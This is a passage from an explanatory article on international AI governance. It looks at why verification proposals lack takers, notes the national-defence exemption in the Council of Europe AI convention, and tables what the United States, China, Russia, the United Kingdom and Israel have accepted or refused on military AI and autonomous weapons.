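Inspectors also do not help when a government does not want the deal. Trump objected to global rules on the grounds that they would constrain AI, and better detection of Chinese violations does not answer that objection. The proposals are most useful to a government that would accept a limit if it could trust the others to keep it, and so far none of the five has publicly taken that position.

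### What each of the five has accepted

In September 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed a binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so all three could sign without changing anything their military hackers do.

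| State | Accepted | Refused or resisted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 nuclear commitment; 2024 nuclear statement; dialogue and incident channel with China; signed the Council of Europe convention | Global AI regulation; the 2026 principles on military AI; a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons |
| China | 2024 nuclear statement; dialogue and incident channel with the United States | The 2026 principles on military AI |
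| Russia | Work on an autonomous weapons "instrument" with no settled legal force | Any mandate to "negotiate" on autonomous weapons |
| United Kingdom | 2022 nuclear commitment; the 2026 principles on military AI; signed the Council of Europe convention | The call for a strict mandate on autonomous weapons |
| Israel | Signed the Council of Europe convention | A timetable for binding rules on autonomous weapons |

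Any of the five could have blocked the work on autonomous weapons, but all let it continue. China has refused little, partly because nobody has yet asked it to agree to something specific and verifiable. Britain's commitments are either voluntary or exempt the work of its intelligence agencies. Russia has accepted the least on AI, although it asks most insistently for binding rules on cyber.
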